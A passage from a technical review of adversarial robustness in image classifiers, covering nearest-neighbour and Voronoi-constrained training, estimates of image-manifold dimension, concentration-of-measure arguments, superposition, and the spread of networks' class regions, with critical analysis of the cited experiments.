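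One experiment on MNIST used ℓ∞ attacks generated against the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. A nearest-neighbour classifier was about as accurate as the network on the attacked images up to ε = 0.3, the radius the network was trained on, and much more accurate beyond that. At ε = 0.5, the nearest-neighbour classifier was 78% accurate, while the network was 39% accurate under a single-step attack and 0% under an iterative one.

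The 78% figure overstates robustness. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give that grey image a single label, so its robust accuracy at this budget cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%. The figure shows only that perturbations made for one network often fail to fool a very different classifier.

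Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also designed an attack on nearest-neighbour classifiers. The attack repeatedly finds the training images nearest to the input, then moves the input away from those of the correct class and towards the others. It fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the adversarially trained network.

They argue that some of these failures are reasonable because the altered digits begin to look like the new class. In one example, they think most people would call the altered 0 an 8, but the network still classified it as a 0 with 91% confidence. If they are right, the network made the error. This is a fair objection to large budgets, but it rests on their own reading of a few images, which they did not ask other people to label.

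### Finding the smallest perturbation

For a single nearest neighbour, the shortest ℓ2 attack can be calculated exactly. The label changes when the input enters the Voronoi cell of a training point from another class. Each cell is a convex region with flat sides, so finding its closest point to the input is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem. Yang and colleagues solved this problem for the cells of other classes and kept the shortest attack. With K neighbours, each possible set of K voters has its own region. For 2,000 training points and K = 5, that means up to 3 × 10¹⁴ regions, far too many to check.

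In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) replaced the exact search with gradient descent. Their attack minimises a smooth substitute for the vote and regularly updates the list of nearby training images as the input moves. On MNIST 3s and 5s with one neighbour, it found perturbations with an average length of 2.75, compared with the exact minimum of 2.48. It took five minutes, while the exact method took 30 hours.

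They then compared several classifiers on the full MNIST dataset, including Deep kNN, a defence that classifies an image by its nearest neighbours, using features from a network's layers instead of raw pixels.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average ℓ2 perturbation, earlier attack | Average ℓ2 perturbation, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five nearest neighbours | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Deep kNN, ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
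| Deep kNN, adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |

On the same scale, a standard attack on networks needed an average perturbation of 1.40 for the ordinary network and 2.83 for the adversarially trained one. Five nearest neighbours therefore appeared more robust than adversarial training under the earlier attack, but were clearly less robust under the new attack, though still more robust than the ordinary network. None of the hybrid defences matched the adversarially trained network either.

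Classifiers based on distances do have one advantage, which is that a lower bound on their robustness is easy to prove. Let w be a stored point with the correct label and v one with a wrong label. To become closer to v than to w, an input x must cross the flat surface midway between them, which is at distance

( ‖x − v‖² − ‖x − w‖² ) / ( 2‖v − w‖ )

No attack shorter than the smallest of these distances over all v can change the label. Nearest-prototype classifiers apply this bound to a small set of learned points instead of the whole training set. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) used such a classifier to obtain the best ℓ2 guarantees on MNIST at the time among methods that do not rely on random sampling.

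The choice of distance matters more on photographs. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that Voráček and Hein's classifier for CIFAR-10 used LPIPS, a distance that compares images by the features a trained network computes from them. It was 80.3% accurate on unperturbed images and provably correct under attack on 40.5%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 71.6% and 9.8% in the same comparison. The attacks were limited by LPIPS distance, so the figures under attack are not comparable with robust accuracy under the usual ℓ∞ budget.

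### Adversarial training with Voronoi constraints

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) tried to combine the generalisation of a neural network with the long reach of Voronoi cells. Their method keeps the two-layer structure of adversarial training but lets the attack search the whole Voronoi cell of each training point instead of a ball:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in Vor(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

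Vor(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − z‖ for every other training point z }

In ℓ2 distance, squaring both sides of the condition on x′ gives

2(z − x)·x′ ≤ ‖z‖² − ‖x‖²

This is linear in x′, so each training point z contributes one flat side to the cell. The attack can use projected gradient descent as before. If a step leaves the cell, a quadratic program finds the nearest point inside it.

Voronoi cells in ℓ∞ distance are not always convex, which makes projection harder. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell instead take gradient steps from x and stop the attack on that image if the next step would break any of the conditions.

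A full check would compare x′ with every other training point. To save time, they use only the ten nearest training points from each of the other classes, or 90 points for a ten-class dataset. They leave out points of the same class because x′ can cross into a neighbouring cell with the same label without needing a different label. The attack can therefore search a larger region than the formula allows. If the check included every training point from the other classes, regions of different classes would still meet only at their borders. With only the ten nearest from each class, the regions may sometimes overlap far from the data.

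Voronoi-cell training does not require choosing an ε, because the distances between training points determine how far the attack may go. The search region is smaller where another class is closer, but it always contains a ball whose radius is half the distance to the nearest training point of another class. According to Yang and colleagues' measurements, that radius is at least 0.37 for every MNIST training image and 0.106 for every CIFAR-10 training image, above the usual training radii of 0.3 and 0.031.

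Larger regions also have a drawback. On the two sheets, the cells of opposite training points share a border, which causes the same conflict as balls of radius 1. Under a perfect attack, a classifier with the ideal boundary has a training loss at least as high as one that gives both classes 50% everywhere. Voronoi-constrained training can work only because the attack in the inner step is imperfect or stops short of the border.

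Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, measure robustness on training data by letting the attacker search the part of each Voronoi cell that lies within ε of the training point. As ε grows without limit, the only classifier with a perfect score is the single-nearest-neighbour classifier, apart from its choices on the cell borders. A network that fully met the Voronoi constraints would therefore make the same predictions as nearest neighbours, including their mistakes on new images. This is a serious limitation for photographs, because nearest neighbours struggle with high-dimensional data, as Sitawarin and Wagner point out. A network can outperform nearest neighbours only in the places where it does not meet the constraints.

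### How well did it work?

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell summarised robustness as the normalised area under the accuracy curve:

area = (1/ε_max) ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

This is the average accuracy over all attack sizes up to ε_max, using the lower of the accuracies under two attacks at each size. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Data | Voronoi-constrained training | Training in balls |
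|---|---|---|
| Two sheets, codimension 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Two sheets, codimension 500 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On the sheets, Voronoi constraints helped at both codimensions but did not reduce the effect of codimension. Ball training and Voronoi training both lost 0.07 between codimension 10 and 500. Since Voronoi cells cover the whole tube, this is further evidence that the balls' poor coverage does not cause the drop under ball training. Gradient descent may instead have more trouble finding a robust boundary when there are more unused directions.

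The largest improvement was on MNIST. At ε = 0.4, the network trained with Voronoi constraints was 76.3% accurate, compared with 2.6% for Mądry and colleagues' ball-based network. But the ball-based network had trained only on perturbations up to 0.3, whereas every Voronoi region allowed perturbations up to at least 0.37. For a fairer comparison, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell retrained the ball-based network with a radius of 0.4. After 100 passes through the data, it was much less robust below 0.3 than the original. After 150 passes, its area under the accuracy curve was 0.76, although its accuracy still dropped sharply beyond 0.4. The larger radius and longer training account for about two thirds of the original 0.14 difference in area, leaving the Voronoi network with an advantage of 0.05.

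On CIFAR-10, the Voronoi-trained network was less accurate on unperturbed images but more robust to large perturbations, and the two effects cancelled out in the area under the accuracy curve. This is probably because the regions are so large, since each contains a ball with more than three times the usual training radius. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found a similar problem with random corruptions. The best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a training radius less than a fifth of the one suggested by the distance between classes, while on a two-dimensional dataset the best radius was about twice the suggested one. The distance between classes is therefore a poor guide to how large a perturbation a network can usefully train on.

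All the areas in the table come from only two attacks, one that takes a single gradient step and one that takes several. The second closely resembles the attack used in ℓ∞ training, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had found that a network can resist the attack it was trained on but fail under others. Their earlier paper included an attack that needs no gradients. It moves an image towards each of the other test images in turn, up to the budget, and checks whether the label changes. This attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 90.6% at ε = 0.3, while the best attack known at the time reduced it to 88.79%. They did not report its effect on the Voronoi-trained network. There appears to be no published test of that network with stronger attacks, so its scores are best read as upper bounds on its robustness.

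### A separate radius for each training point

In *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), Balaji and colleagues kept the ball but let its radius vary between training points, reasoning that some images lie closer than others to a different class. Training starts with the same radius for every image, usually for ten passes through the data on CIFAR-10. After that, each image has its own radius εᵢ. If an attack within εᵢ fails to fool the network, the radius increases by a constant factor, and if the attack succeeds, the radius decreases.

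Max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, which Ding and colleagues proposed, works directly on the distance to the decision boundary. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) gives its objective as

min over θ of [ Σ max(0, d_max − d(xᵢ)) + β Σ L(θ, xⱼ, yⱼ) ]

The first sum runs over the correctly classified training images, and d(xᵢ) is the distance from xᵢ to the boundary, which the method estimates with a line search. Training pushes the boundary away from each of these images until the distance is at least d_max. The second sum runs over the misclassified images and uses the ordinary loss, weighted by β, because robustness around a wrong prediction is useless.

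Both methods base the radius on the network's current boundary, whereas Voronoi constraints depend only on the training data. An image that is hard for the network to classify therefore gets a small radius under Balaji and colleagues' rule, even if no other class is nearby. The rule makes training easier and improves accuracy on unperturbed images, but it requires the least robustness where the network is weakest. Voronoi constraints have the opposite problem, since they allow large perturbations wherever the data are sparse, whether or not the network can learn to resist them.

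*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) calculates a radius for each image from a fixed formula instead of searching for one, and gives much larger radii to images on which the network is already robust. It also reports that MMA was no more robust than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. Voronoi-constrained training has not yet been tested under AutoAttack.

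## Do adversarial examples of real images leave the data manifold?

Nobody knows the exact manifold of any set of photographs, or its dimension k, so researchers can only judge whether an adversarial example is off the manifold by using an estimate of the manifold. On artificial data with a known manifold, they have found adversarial examples both on and off it.

### How many dimensions do images have?

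Haldar and colleagues estimated k for two benchmarks with three methods:

| Images | Input dimension (d) | Local principal components | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |

Global principal component analysis gives much larger numbers. Melamed and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 and needed 216 directions to account for 95% of the variance.

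The global method finds the flat subspace that captures most of the variation in the whole dataset. It overstates the dimension of a curved manifold. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but spans a two-dimensional plane. The estimate also depends on how much of the variation the subspace must capture. If every direction with any variation counts, the estimate for MNIST 3s and 7s is about 639 out of 784. Pixel noise raises the estimate by adding a little variance in every direction. Sample size limits it, because n images can vary in at most n − 1 directions.

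Local principal component analysis applies the same idea to one image and its nearest neighbours, where the manifold should be almost flat. It usually counts the directions whose variance exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest variance. This cut-off may explain why CIFAR-10 has a lower estimated dimension than MNIST here but a higher one with the other methods. If neighbouring photographs differ mostly in brightness and a few broad patterns of light, finer variation falls below the cut-off. In a sparse sample the neighbours are far apart, so the manifold's curvature can add spurious directions to the count.

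The other two methods use only distances. On a k-dimensional manifold, the number of points within a short distance s of a given point grows like s^k. The maximum likelihood method finds the k that best fits the distances to the nearest few neighbours, here five. The two-nearest-neighbour method uses the ratio of the second distance, s₂, to the first, s₁. The nearest point is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius s₂, so the chance that the ratio exceeds t is

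P(s₂/s₁ > t) = t^(−k)

The median ratio is therefore 2^(1/k), which is 1.047 for k = 15 and 1.023 for k = 30. A small distortion of the distances can greatly change the estimate.

Noise raises both estimates. Independent noise of standard deviation σ on each of an image's d pixel values adds about 2dσ² to every squared distance. This moves the ratios of neighbour distances closer to 1 and multiplies the estimate by about 1 + 2dσ²/s², where s is the distance between neighbours without noise. For CIFAR-10-sized images whose neighbours are 5 apart, noise with σ = 0.05 would raise an estimate of 20 to about 32.

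Small samples lower the estimates. If 50,000 points fill a 20-dimensional cube evenly, a point's nearest neighbour is typically at least 0.7 of the cube's side away. A ball of that radius sticks out of the cube even when it is centred in the cube, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than s^k, which makes k seem smaller than it is.

These uncertainties matter little for codimension, since CIFAR-10 would still have a codimension of 2,856 even if k were 216. But they greatly affect sampling, because the ball learner's disadvantage against nearest neighbours is at least 2^(k/2), which is about 23 for k = 9 and 65,536 for k = 32.

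### Errors on two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) looked for adversarial examples on the data manifold itself. Their two classes were spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Each sphere has dimension k = 499 and codimension 1, and half the gap between them, r, is 0.15. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points.

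Their attack raised the loss step by step and rescaled the input to its original length after each step, so the input stayed on its sphere. The attack still found errors, and the nearest was on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they trained the same network in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

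On a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier's error region can be tiny and still lie close to most points. Suppose the region is a cap, consisting of all points on the unit sphere in d dimensions whose first coordinate exceeds α/√d. When d is large, each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so the error rate is about 1 − Φ(α), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A typical point has a first coordinate near 0 and lies about α/√d from the cap. By an isoperimetric inequality, no other region of the same size is further from a random point on average, so the average distance to the nearest error is at most about α/√d for every classifier with that error rate.

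In 500 dimensions, the distance limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one error in 10 million points. Doubling the limit of 0.10 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances were close to this limit. On the spheres, the networks could therefore increase the distances substantially only by making fewer errors.

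One network design shows how such an accurate network can still make mistakes. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly if all of them lie between 1/1.3² and 1. With unlimited training data, all the coefficients fell within this range. With a million training points, well over half fell outside it, yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. At a random point, the effects of the wrong coefficients balance out, but an attacker can move the input towards an axis where one wrong coefficient dominates.

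Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the spheres were "under-sampled". They are right, but no dataset could cover a 499-dimensional manifold densely enough to meet their nearest-neighbour condition. Even for a vanishingly small ε, the condition requires a δ-cover with δ = 0.3, which here takes more than 10²⁶⁰ points. Their own circles are at the opposite extreme, with k = 1, a dense sample and up to 499 unused directions. The spheres show that errors on the manifold can cause adversarial examples, but these also occur with the circles, where the network labels the manifold almost perfectly.

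MNIST appears to be closer to the second case. Gilmer and colleagues defined a hypothetical error region containing the most extreme 1% of digits along the direction of greatest variance. The average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of only 1.3, so its test error rate alone does not require its adversarial examples to be so close. When the researchers cut off digits along a low-variance direction instead, the region contained only 0.01% of the digits but was 0.084 away on average, which is the same effect as boundary tilting.

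### Attacks on letters, digits and clothes

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared the two kinds of attack on the same networks. They built a dataset, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each letter at random and drew it as a 28 by 28 image. The manifold for a given letter and typeface is therefore known exactly and has six dimensions.

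They first ran an ordinary ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.3 and searched for the closest point on the manifold to each adversarial example. The closest point was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was nearly the full length of the perturbation, and the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image by the subspace through 50 neighbours.

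Random perturbations would produce much of this result, as in the angle test on the circles. The perpendicular part of a random perturbation is typically more than 99% of its length for the six-dimensional manifold and about 97% for the 50-dimensional subspace. The result confirms that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but it doesn't show that they target directions in which the data do not vary.

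Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If training has made the loss constant on the manifold near an image, the gradient of the loss must be perpendicular to the manifold there. Real training only brings the loss close to constant, so the gradient can still have a small component along the manifold.

The on-manifold attack changed the settings of the drawing program instead of the pixels. For real images, a generator trained on each class turned a short list of numbers into an image, and the attack changed those numbers. The altered image had to keep its true label. This attack also worked, although successes were much harder to find. It made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

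The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, and the two rates followed each other closely on FONTS and EMNIST. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, which more data can remove, while ordinary ones are a separate problem. Kindermans and Staats later found the same contrast with a network trained on 66 million drawings of curves.

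The supposedly on-manifold examples are certain to lie on the manifold only for FONTS. A trained generator produces some images that no real dataset would contain, so some of the examples for digits and clothes may be slightly off the manifold. Most of the examples for small photographs of faces did not look realistic.

It is easy to confuse how close an image is to the decision boundary with the route an attack takes to get there. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds a general theory on this distinction. It gives each point on the manifold an "escape energy", the smallest perturbation that takes the point to the boundary, and analyses the path of a particular attack separately. A network can therefore have errors on the manifold even when every practical attack finds a shorter path off it.

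### Is high input dimension enough?

A rival explanation is that adversarial examples arise from the geometry of the input space. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills at least half of the space, a property called concentration of measure. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes such results for spheres, balls and cubes. However one divides these spaces into a few parts of reasonable size, most points lie close to a different part.

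Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for images, which are points in a cube because every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class, where evenly spread data would have density 1. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

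1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The printed theorem has a factor of 2 too many in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct.)

For a class spread evenly over half of the cube, U is 2, so at ε = 1 the probability is at least 98.6% for any classifier. Two random points of the cube are about 22.6 apart in 3,072 dimensions, so a change of length 1 is relatively small.

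The theorem guarantees nothing if the data lie on a manifold, because a set of lower dimension has no volume and U is therefore infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the manifold with a little noise, which makes U finite but still enormous. If a class fills only half of the range of each pixel value, U is 2^d, and for a CIFAR-10-sized image the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points. In geometric terms, the theorem describes data of codimension 0 with no gap between the classes.

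Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubt that dimension is the cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness then grows by exactly a factor of b. Distances between images grow by the same factor, so robustness relative to those distances doesn't change. Adversarially trained networks followed this pattern, and withstood ℓ2 perturbations about twice as large on 112-pixel-wide images as on 56-pixel-wide ones. Networks trained without attacks became easier to fool as the images grew, which suggests a weakness of training rather than a limit set by the data.

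Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs, but the wider spacing between digit classes may be a simpler contributing factor. Among 10,000 images from each dataset, the closest digits of different classes are 3.03 apart at the original size, and therefore 6.06 apart at 56 by 56, compared with 3.61 for CIFAR-10.

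### Photographs at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether image classes are spread out enough for the concentration theorems to apply. They used photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images classed by which of ten programs made them. For each class, they drew the smallest box that contains the data and is aligned with its principal components. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λd), so the geometric mean of its widths is e^(−λ).

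For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the width fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The other two datasets showed the same trend. With values like these, the lower bound on probability in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is below zero for perturbations of realistic size.

Part of the rise in λ is probably an artefact of sampling. At 96 by 96 pixels the box has 27,648 dimensions, and each seed class had about 30,000 images, all altered copies of 300 originals. A sample that small understates the spread in the directions with the least variance. If the images were independent and varied equally in all directions, this would add about 0.4 to λ, out of a rise of 2.1. The altered copies are not independent, so the true effect may be larger. But λ is already too high for the theorem to be useful at 32 by 32 pixels, where there are ten times as many images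 as dimensions.

The theorem remains true, but its assumption fails for these images. Pal and colleagues had shown that robust classifiers can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with d, and that they do exist if the classes are also well separated. The measurements support the concentration condition, but nobody has a practical way to fully check the separation condition.

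Attacks nevertheless became easier as resolution increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, with four designs and four training or defence methods, on images between 64 and 400 pixels wide. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that an attack needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the change needed fell about sixfold on the food photographs and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated images. The total ℓ2 length of the perturbation on food photographs rose from 2.0 to 5.2, but distances between images rise about 6.25-fold over the same range, so the perturbation became smaller relative to those distances.

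One of the four designs resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to a fixed, pre-trained encoder. Without any defence, it also became easier to fool, by a factor of 6.5 on the food photographs, so the size of the network's own input cannot be the only reason. Larger photographs also contain finer detail, which gives the classifier more to learn from and the attacker more to change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

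### Separating the three dimensions

Because d is the sum of k and the codimension, no experiment can change one of the three and hold both others fixed. The existing experiments each change at least two:

| Experiment | Input dimension (d) | Manifold dimension (k) | Codimension | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, circles | rises | 1 | rises | falls |
| Gilmer and colleagues, spheres | rises | rises | 1 | falls |
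| Haldar and colleagues, simulated clusters | rises | 100 | rises | falls, then levels off |
| Haldar and colleagues, simulated clusters | 2,000 | rises | falls | rises |

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell presented codimension as an alternative to input dimension, which they say earlier work had blamed for adversarial examples. Their circles can't show which is responsible, because both rise together, as they also do in tests that pad images or raise their resolution. The circles do rule out k as the only cause, and the spheres do the same for codimension.

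The last experiment in the table comes closest to separating codimension from input dimension, since it fixes d. Its result favours codimension, but raising k from 100 to 400 also doubles the gap between the classes, because the distance between cluster centres in the simulation grows like √k. The wider gap alone could make the networks more robust. A cleaner test would rescale the data to keep the gap constant.

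For photographs, d and the codimension are nearly equal. It is more useful to ask how much of an attack's effect comes from directions that carry no information about the label.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that those directions often do carry information, because images contain patterns that predict the label on new data but that an attacker can reverse with a small change. Training only for accuracy encourages a network to use these patterns. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) presents this as a direct challenge to the idea that adversarial examples are artefacts outside the data manifold.

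The account explains how networks could learn from mislabelled adversarial images, and why attacks transfer between networks. Such patterns could work as in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where many weak signals together identify the class. Suppose 1,000 pixel values average +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The sign of a single value predicts the label correctly 54% of the time, and the sign of the sum does so 99.9% of the time. Shifting every value by 0.02, an ℓ∞ change of 0.02, can make one class statistically identical to the other.

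The two accounts conflict here. Under the geometric account, every point in the ε-tube has the label of the nearby manifold, so whatever an attack adds is meaningless. But in the example, the attacked input contains real statistical evidence for the other class. The codimension and the half-gap are both 0, as in the Gaussian model.

They are compatible if the data vary slightly in many directions. A direction with zero variance can't help predict anything, so predictive features must lie in directions with some variation. In the model of Haldar and colleagues, the small offsets between clusters are both predictive and nearly perpendicular to each cluster. Some of Nakkiran's attacks transferred between networks and others did not, which suggests that real networks have both predictive and arbitrary slopes. The resolution tests also fit this mixture. Robustness fell most steeply in the task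 of identifying which program had generated an image, which probably depends on faint traces.

Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks stayed about as effective when networks were trained on more data. Unconstrained directions would explain this, but so would fragile features, since a larger dataset helps a network learn those too.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition inside the network causes adversarial examples. A layer with n neurons has only n perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more than n features in superposition, along directions that overlap slightly. Ordinary inputs activate few features, so the interference is small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with a target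 feature, activating each by 0.1 changes the target by 1.

They tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable, except for a dip where features were stored in opposite pairs. With the attack used in earlier work, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and a network trained normally had about twice as much interference between features.

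Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. It rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests that they have less superposition. But these networks may simply retain less information about the image, which would also make their activity easier to rebuild. A multi-step attack also raised the number of active features in the last of the four stages from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

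Adversarial examples can occur without superposition. A linear classifier with leftover weights on unused coordinates has adversarial examples even though it stores no features. Superposition also doesn't obviously explain why appending zeros to the coordinates of points on two circles makes a network less robust, because the zeros add no features to store.

In the small networks, however, the two accounts are hard to tell apart. When each feature is present 10% of the time, an average input has 10 non-zero values out of 100. It therefore lies on one of many flat 10-dimensional pieces, each with codimension 90, and an attack that switches on absent features moves off that piece. Making features rarer increased both the codimension of the data and superposition. The adversarial training experiment avoids this problem because it reduced superposition without changing the original data. But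 adversarial training also directly changes the networks' slopes in directions off the data, so the experiment does not show which change made the networks more robust.

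## How far do trained networks' class regions extend beyond real images?

Attacks search the space close to real images. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues instead searched the whole input space for anything that a network confidently assigns to a class, whether or not it looks like a member. They define a class region, which they call a "perceptual manifold", as all inputs that the network assigns to the class with probability above 0.9 (0.8 for ImageNet). They found that these regions extend in nearly every direction of the input space. They think adversarial examples exist because this puts every image close to every class region.

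### Sampling a class region

Each sample starts as random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent then raises the probability of the chosen class until it passes the threshold, while keeping the pixel values in range. Salvatore and colleagues collected up to a million such images per class and measured their spread with two statistics.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁ to λ_d of the samples along their principal components:

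participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

If the samples vary equally in m directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is m. Uneven variances lower it. For example, in 3,072 dimensions, if the standard deviation in one direction is ten times as large as in each of the others, the ratio falls from 3,072 to 769, even though the samples still vary in every direction.

The second statistic is the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, which researchers also use for real images. For class regions it gives only a lower bound, because it was still rising with the logarithm of the sample size at a million samples.

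| Network and images | Input dimension (d) | Participation ratio, class region | Participation ratio, real images | Two-neighbour estimate, class region | Two-neighbour estimate, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 | at least 500 | 20 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 250 | 10 | 150 | 24 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
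| CLIP, full-size images of rooms and buildings | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 | at least 3,450 | 45 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 | not measured | not measured |

The CLIP network scores how well an image matches a text, and its region for a given description contains the images that score above 0.6. Real photographs score only about 0.3 for a description such as "an image of a cat", and noise scores about 0.25, so the regions exclude nearly all the photographs in the comparison. The region for a meaningless string of letters had about the same effective dimension as the regions for real descriptions.

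### What the figure of 3,060 measures

A network's output is continuous, so if it gives a class a probability above 0.9 at some input, it also does so throughout a small ball around that input. The class region of every network, robust or not, therefore has strict dimension d. The figures in the table instead describe how one set of samples spreads, which depends on how the samples were made.

The starting noise alone would produce almost the same figures. A participation ratio from a finite sample is biased, because the calculation compares every sample with itself as well as with the others. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) corrects this by averaging only over distinct samples. Without the correction, N images of pure noise have a measured ratio of about

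d / (1 + d/N)

For a million images, this is 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at ImageNet size. The standard networks' reported values, about 3,060 and just over 130,000, are what the method would give if it returned its starting images unchanged.

It is still striking that a very small change to random noise makes a standard network classify it as a truck with over 90% confidence. But the participation ratio mostly reflects the noise. If the search started from photographs, equally small changes would hardly affect their spread, and the ratio for the same class region would stay near 10.

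The comparison with people has a similar weakness. Salvatore and colleagues use real photographs to represent everything a person would recognise as a cat, but people also recognise cats in noisy photographs. Adding pixel noise with half the total variance of the photographs would more than double their participation ratio.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with vulnerability. The class region is a solid ellipsoid of dimension q, with its centre at a random point of the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is about

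(d − q)/6 + max( 0, √(q/6) − R )²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random points of the cube has variance 1/6 in each coordinate. Each of the d − q directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other q directions, the point is about √(q/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond R counts.

In simulations with d = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives only 11 for full-dimensional ellipsoids, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a ball. A squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, which is four times the longest ℓ2 perturbation that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows, so even a full-dimensional region in this model is too far away to explain ordinary adversarial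 examples.

The formula also shows that size matters as much as dimension. The expected squared distance from a random point to a full-dimensional ball of radius 1 is about 468, only slightly less than the 512 between two random points. Shrinking every deviation from the average by the same factor leaves the participation ratio unchanged, so a high ratio is not evidence that a region has a large volume. No input can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the class regions cannot overlap. With ten classes, the regions therefore fill on average at most a tenth of the cube each.

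### Robust networks have lower figures

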